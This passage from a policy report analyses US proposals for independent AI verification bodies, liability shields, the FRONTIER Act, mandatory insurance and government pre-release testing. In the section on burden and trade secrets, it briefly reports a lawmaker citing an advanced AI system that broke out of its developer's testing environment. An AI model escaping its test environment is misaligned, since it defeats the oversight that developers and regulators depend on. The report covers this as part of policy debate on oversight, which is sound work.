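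Fathom usually describes IVOs as voluntary. Its *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes a scheme in which the government sets the standards, licensed organisations check whether AI systems meet them, and companies opt in to gain customers' trust and more legal certainty. Fathom says it gets its funding from philanthropists and takes no corporate donations.

The policy writer Dean Ball proposed a strong version of this exchange. *Liability for Misuse of Models* describes his proposal as shielding a developer that met a licensed private body's standards from lawsuits for damages when customers misused its models. California's SB 813, which Fathom backed, would have offered developers a similar shield if they met the standards of a body that the state attorney general had accredited. The bill failed in 2026.

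Connecticut passed a milder version that spring as part of SB 5, a broad AI law. Its consumer protection department may approve up to five IVOs in a multiyear pilot. Certification will help a company defend itself in court but won't fully protect it. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, asked the governor to veto SB 5, warning of fragmented regulation, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Virginia has ordered a study of IVOs.

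Legal protection raises m, the value of a certificate to the company. If a chatbot maker expects lawsuits to cost $5 million a year, full protection is worth $5 million a year, and protection that works in half the cases is worth $2.5 million. Either would justify paying $1 million for a certificate.

A full shield could also make products less safe. Suppose the fear of lawsuits would lead a company to spend $2 million on precautions, but its certifier asks for only $1 million worth. Once shielded, the company has no financial reason to spend the rest. The certifier has little reason to ask for more, because the company could switch certifiers or go without a certificate. Careless companies would gain the most from the shield, because they expect the most lawsuits. Connecticut's approach seems better on this point, since a certified company can still lose in court.

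The best argument for opt-in schemes is that courts act slowly, and only after somebody has been hurt. The threat of a lawsuit gives a well-meaning company little guidance, while a certificate sets a clear target. A pilot also lets a state find out whether competent verifiers exist before it makes certification compulsory. Hadfield considers voluntary schemes suitable for everyday but serious risks, such as a chatbot that encourages a teenager to self-harm, and thinks catastrophic risks call for a mandate. That division is sensible, because possible lawsuits over everyday harms give a company a reason to seek protection, but the damage from a catastrophe might far exceed anything the company could pay.

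### Burden, trade secrets and barriers to entry

The sponsors present the bill as narrow. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), Representative Scott Franklin argues that thresholds based on AI spending will exempt start-ups. Erin Houchin, another sponsor, cites an advanced AI system that had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week. Without the bill, companies might keep such incidents secret. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, expects outside assessments to show how developers use their models internally.

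OpenAI supports parts of the bill. According to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, this was the first time the company had endorsed a federal requirement for outside assessment. OpenAI already invites outside assessors, so it has reason to want its competitors to face the same scrutiny. It may also expect the requirement to be easy to meet.

The trade group NetChoice objected to the June draft's "aggressive auditing regime", which it said could endanger companies' trade secrets. The risk is real, since an IVO would see unredacted records and its staff might later work for a competitor. The July bill lets developers redact trade secrets from public reports and impose narrow confidentiality and security rules on IVOs. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an AI safety advocacy group, argues that relying on IVOs is less risky than doing without them.

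Expense is a weaker objection for the largest companies. At the hypothetical rate used earlier, six assessors working all year would cost about 0.01% of Northgate's revenue. Companies also don't need an IVO's approval before releasing a model, so a routine assessment wouldn't delay the release. For a company just inside the "large" class, an $800,000 compliance audit could cost almost 5% of yearly revenue. But such a company has spent at least $1 billion on AI in three years, and the audit would add only about 0.24% to that spending.

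Matt Schruers, CCIA's president, wants lawmakers to define what an AI audit would measure before they require one. He suggests drawing on established bodies such as ISO (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Companies are entitled to know what a regulator expects of them, and vague criteria would make it harder to prove that an audit was lenient. However, ISO's existing AI certificate leaves companies to decide how much risk is acceptable, and waiting for a full set of safety tests might take years. Under the bill's compromise, each IVO proposes its methods and an official approves them. Companies would then know the criteria in advance, but two IVOs could use different criteria, and developers could pick the IVO with the easier ones.

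The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a civil liberties group, has the opposite worry, that the rules will suit the companies too well. According to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026), CDT warned in a September paper about capture and "regulatory moats", rules that protect established companies from new competitors.

The thresholds partly address this concern, because a newcomer wouldn't need an IVO until it had spent at least $10 billion. But a moat could still develop if the first IVOs, having learned their work at a handful of established developers, came to regard those companies' methods as the only safe ones. A growing competitor with a different approach would then have trouble passing. The bill requires GAO, the audit office of Congress, to report every year on whether the market for IVOs is competitive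 and independent of the industry. These reports might reveal the problem, but GAO can only recommend changes.

Bogen, who runs CDT's AI governance work and used to work on responsible AI at Meta, also argues that outside testers alone can't change companies' behaviour. Northgate's refusal is a case where they aren't enough, and Congress could respond by penalising a developer that ignores a necessary correction without offering an equally effective one. CDT also notes that industry proposals mostly concern catastrophes and may neglect civil rights. The FRONTIER Act has the same limit, but would leave states free to regulate how businesses use AI.

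### Mandatory insurance

The AI Frontiers essay proposes replacing the developer's chosen verifier with compulsory liability insurance. An IVO may lose its licence for misjudging a model, but an insurer would have to pay the resulting claims, so it would want accurate assessments. It could also charge careless developers more.

An article from the Institute for Law & AI compares this with fire insurance. Fireproofing a house also protects the neighbours, but the owner has little reason to pay for their protection. An insurer that covers the whole street has more reason to encourage fireproofing, because it also insures the neighbours' houses. For AI, the comparison depends on liability law. An insurer pays only what the developer owes, so it won't demand precautions against harms for which no court would hold the developer liable. Trout (2024) therefore argues elsewhere for strict liability,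 under which victims would not have to prove that the developer was negligent.

As with voluntary insurance, the policy limit caps how much an insurer can save by preventing a catastrophe. Suppose a developer has $1 billion of cover and a 1% yearly chance of causing a catastrophe that would cost $100 billion. A safeguard that halves the chance saves the insurer $5 million a year on average, but it saves society $500 million.

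Insurers may also be unable to judge the risk. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the think tank CSIS, points out that insurers can't see whether the companies they insure have the safeguards they claim. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and insurers still never developed a way to verify customers' security well enough to make them safer. Some insurers are already withdrawing. According to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*, AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have asked for government permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots. If insurance became compulsory and nobody sold it, developers would face the same problem as device makers who couldn't find a notified body.

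Trout proposes that the government provide the insurance. Developers above a computing threshold would have to join and pay a fee for each training run. Government and outside experts would model the risks to set the fees, and would research ways to reduce those risks. This would remove the shortage of insurers and could cover losses that no private company would accept. But Trout recommends basing the fee on effective computing power. If nothing else affected the price, a careful and a careless developer would pay the same for equally large models, and the fee would discourage large models without rewarding safety.

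Insurance would therefore work better alongside verifiers than in place of them. An insurer needs someone to inspect the developer, and it could choose and pay the IVO itself. The IVO would then work for a company that loses money, up to the policy limit, when an assessment is too lenient.

### Government testers or an industry body

Representative Josh Gottheimer wants the government to do the testing. His American AI Security Act, introduced with the Republican Mike Lawler on 10 November 2026, would give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to powerful models before release, as MeriTalk reports. The agency would look for abilities that could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It would have 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension, and developers would generally have to follow its recommendations before releasing the model.

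Gottheimer argues that outside testers can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review. The argument is strong in the case of weapons tests, where the assessor may need secret knowledge to recognise a dangerous answer. The NSA also doesn't risk losing a client if it finds a model unsafe. Unlike the FRONTIER Act's routine assessments, its review could stop an unsafe release before anyone used the model.

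At the invented rate of $200 million a month used earlier, a 60-day delay would cost Northgate about $400 million. The bill limits the delay by letting developers release a model if the government misses its deadline, but an understaffed agency would then approve models by default. A review before release could also come too late for models that developers already use internally.

Hadfield adds that the government can't always settle a dispute by itself. In June 2026, the government ordered Anthropic to cut off access to its Fable 5 model days after the launch, citing national security. Anthropic disputed the danger, and Hadfield wrote that the government had shown almost none of its evidence. An IVO's report would give both sides findings to base their arguments on. The FRONTIER Act would also require the government to justify an emergency order at a hearing if the developer asked for one.

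According to MeriTalk, Senator Maria Cantwell's October framework would combine public and private testing. The standards agency NIST would write safety standards, government and independent experts would both test models, and auditors would check compliance before release.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, favours an industry standards body. One precedent is FINRA, a private membership organisation that regulates American stockbrokers with authority from the government. An AI standards body could draw on developers' own experts and update its rules quickly. Its members could also agree to the same delay for safety tests.

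Clark and Hadfield object that self-regulation leaves most of the power with companies that have a conflict of interest and don't answer to elected officials. Cooperation among companies can also lower standards, as when BMW, Daimler and Volkswagen agreed to fit exhaust-fluid tanks that were too small. A government would therefore need the power to reject an industry body's rules and check how the body applied them. Such a body might be more useful for developing tests than for deciding how much danger the public should accept.

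### The bill and the new Congress

The FRONTIER Act hasn't left committee. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that it was referred to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and other committees on the day it was introduced. It had 11 co-sponsors by mid-November, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). If it doesn't pass before the new Congress begins in January 2027, a member will have to reintroduce it.

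The FRONTIER Act's future text is uncertain, mainly because of state laws. The July version would stop states from imposing new transparency, outside audit and incident reporting requirements on AI developers for catastrophic risks. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. AVERI, the institute that promotes frontier AI audits, supports the bill but wants state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements are ready. In the Northgate example, California's duty to publish a framework could end in March 2027, up to a year before the federal duty begins.

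On 19 November Trahan published an outline, but not the full text, of a new version of the bill that would let stricter state laws survive. It would also require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. The Illinois audit might survive under the new version, but somebody would have to decide whether it was stricter than the federal one, a problem that Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises. A state audit that covers fewer topics but allows fewer excuses would be hard to rank.

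Democrats will control both houses of Congress, and their voters want action on AI, but President Trump can still veto a bill. His executive order of June 2026 set up a framework for developers to voluntarily give the government access to new models before release, and expressly ruled out using it for compulsory licensing. At a debate on 1 December, Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, was not confident that Congress would pass a comprehensive AI law within 12 months. Alan Butler, who heads the privacy group EPIC, didn't expect one to be signed in that time either. Fiefia said that Utah was considering compulsory audits of its own and was still working out what to do about companies choosing and paying their own auditors.
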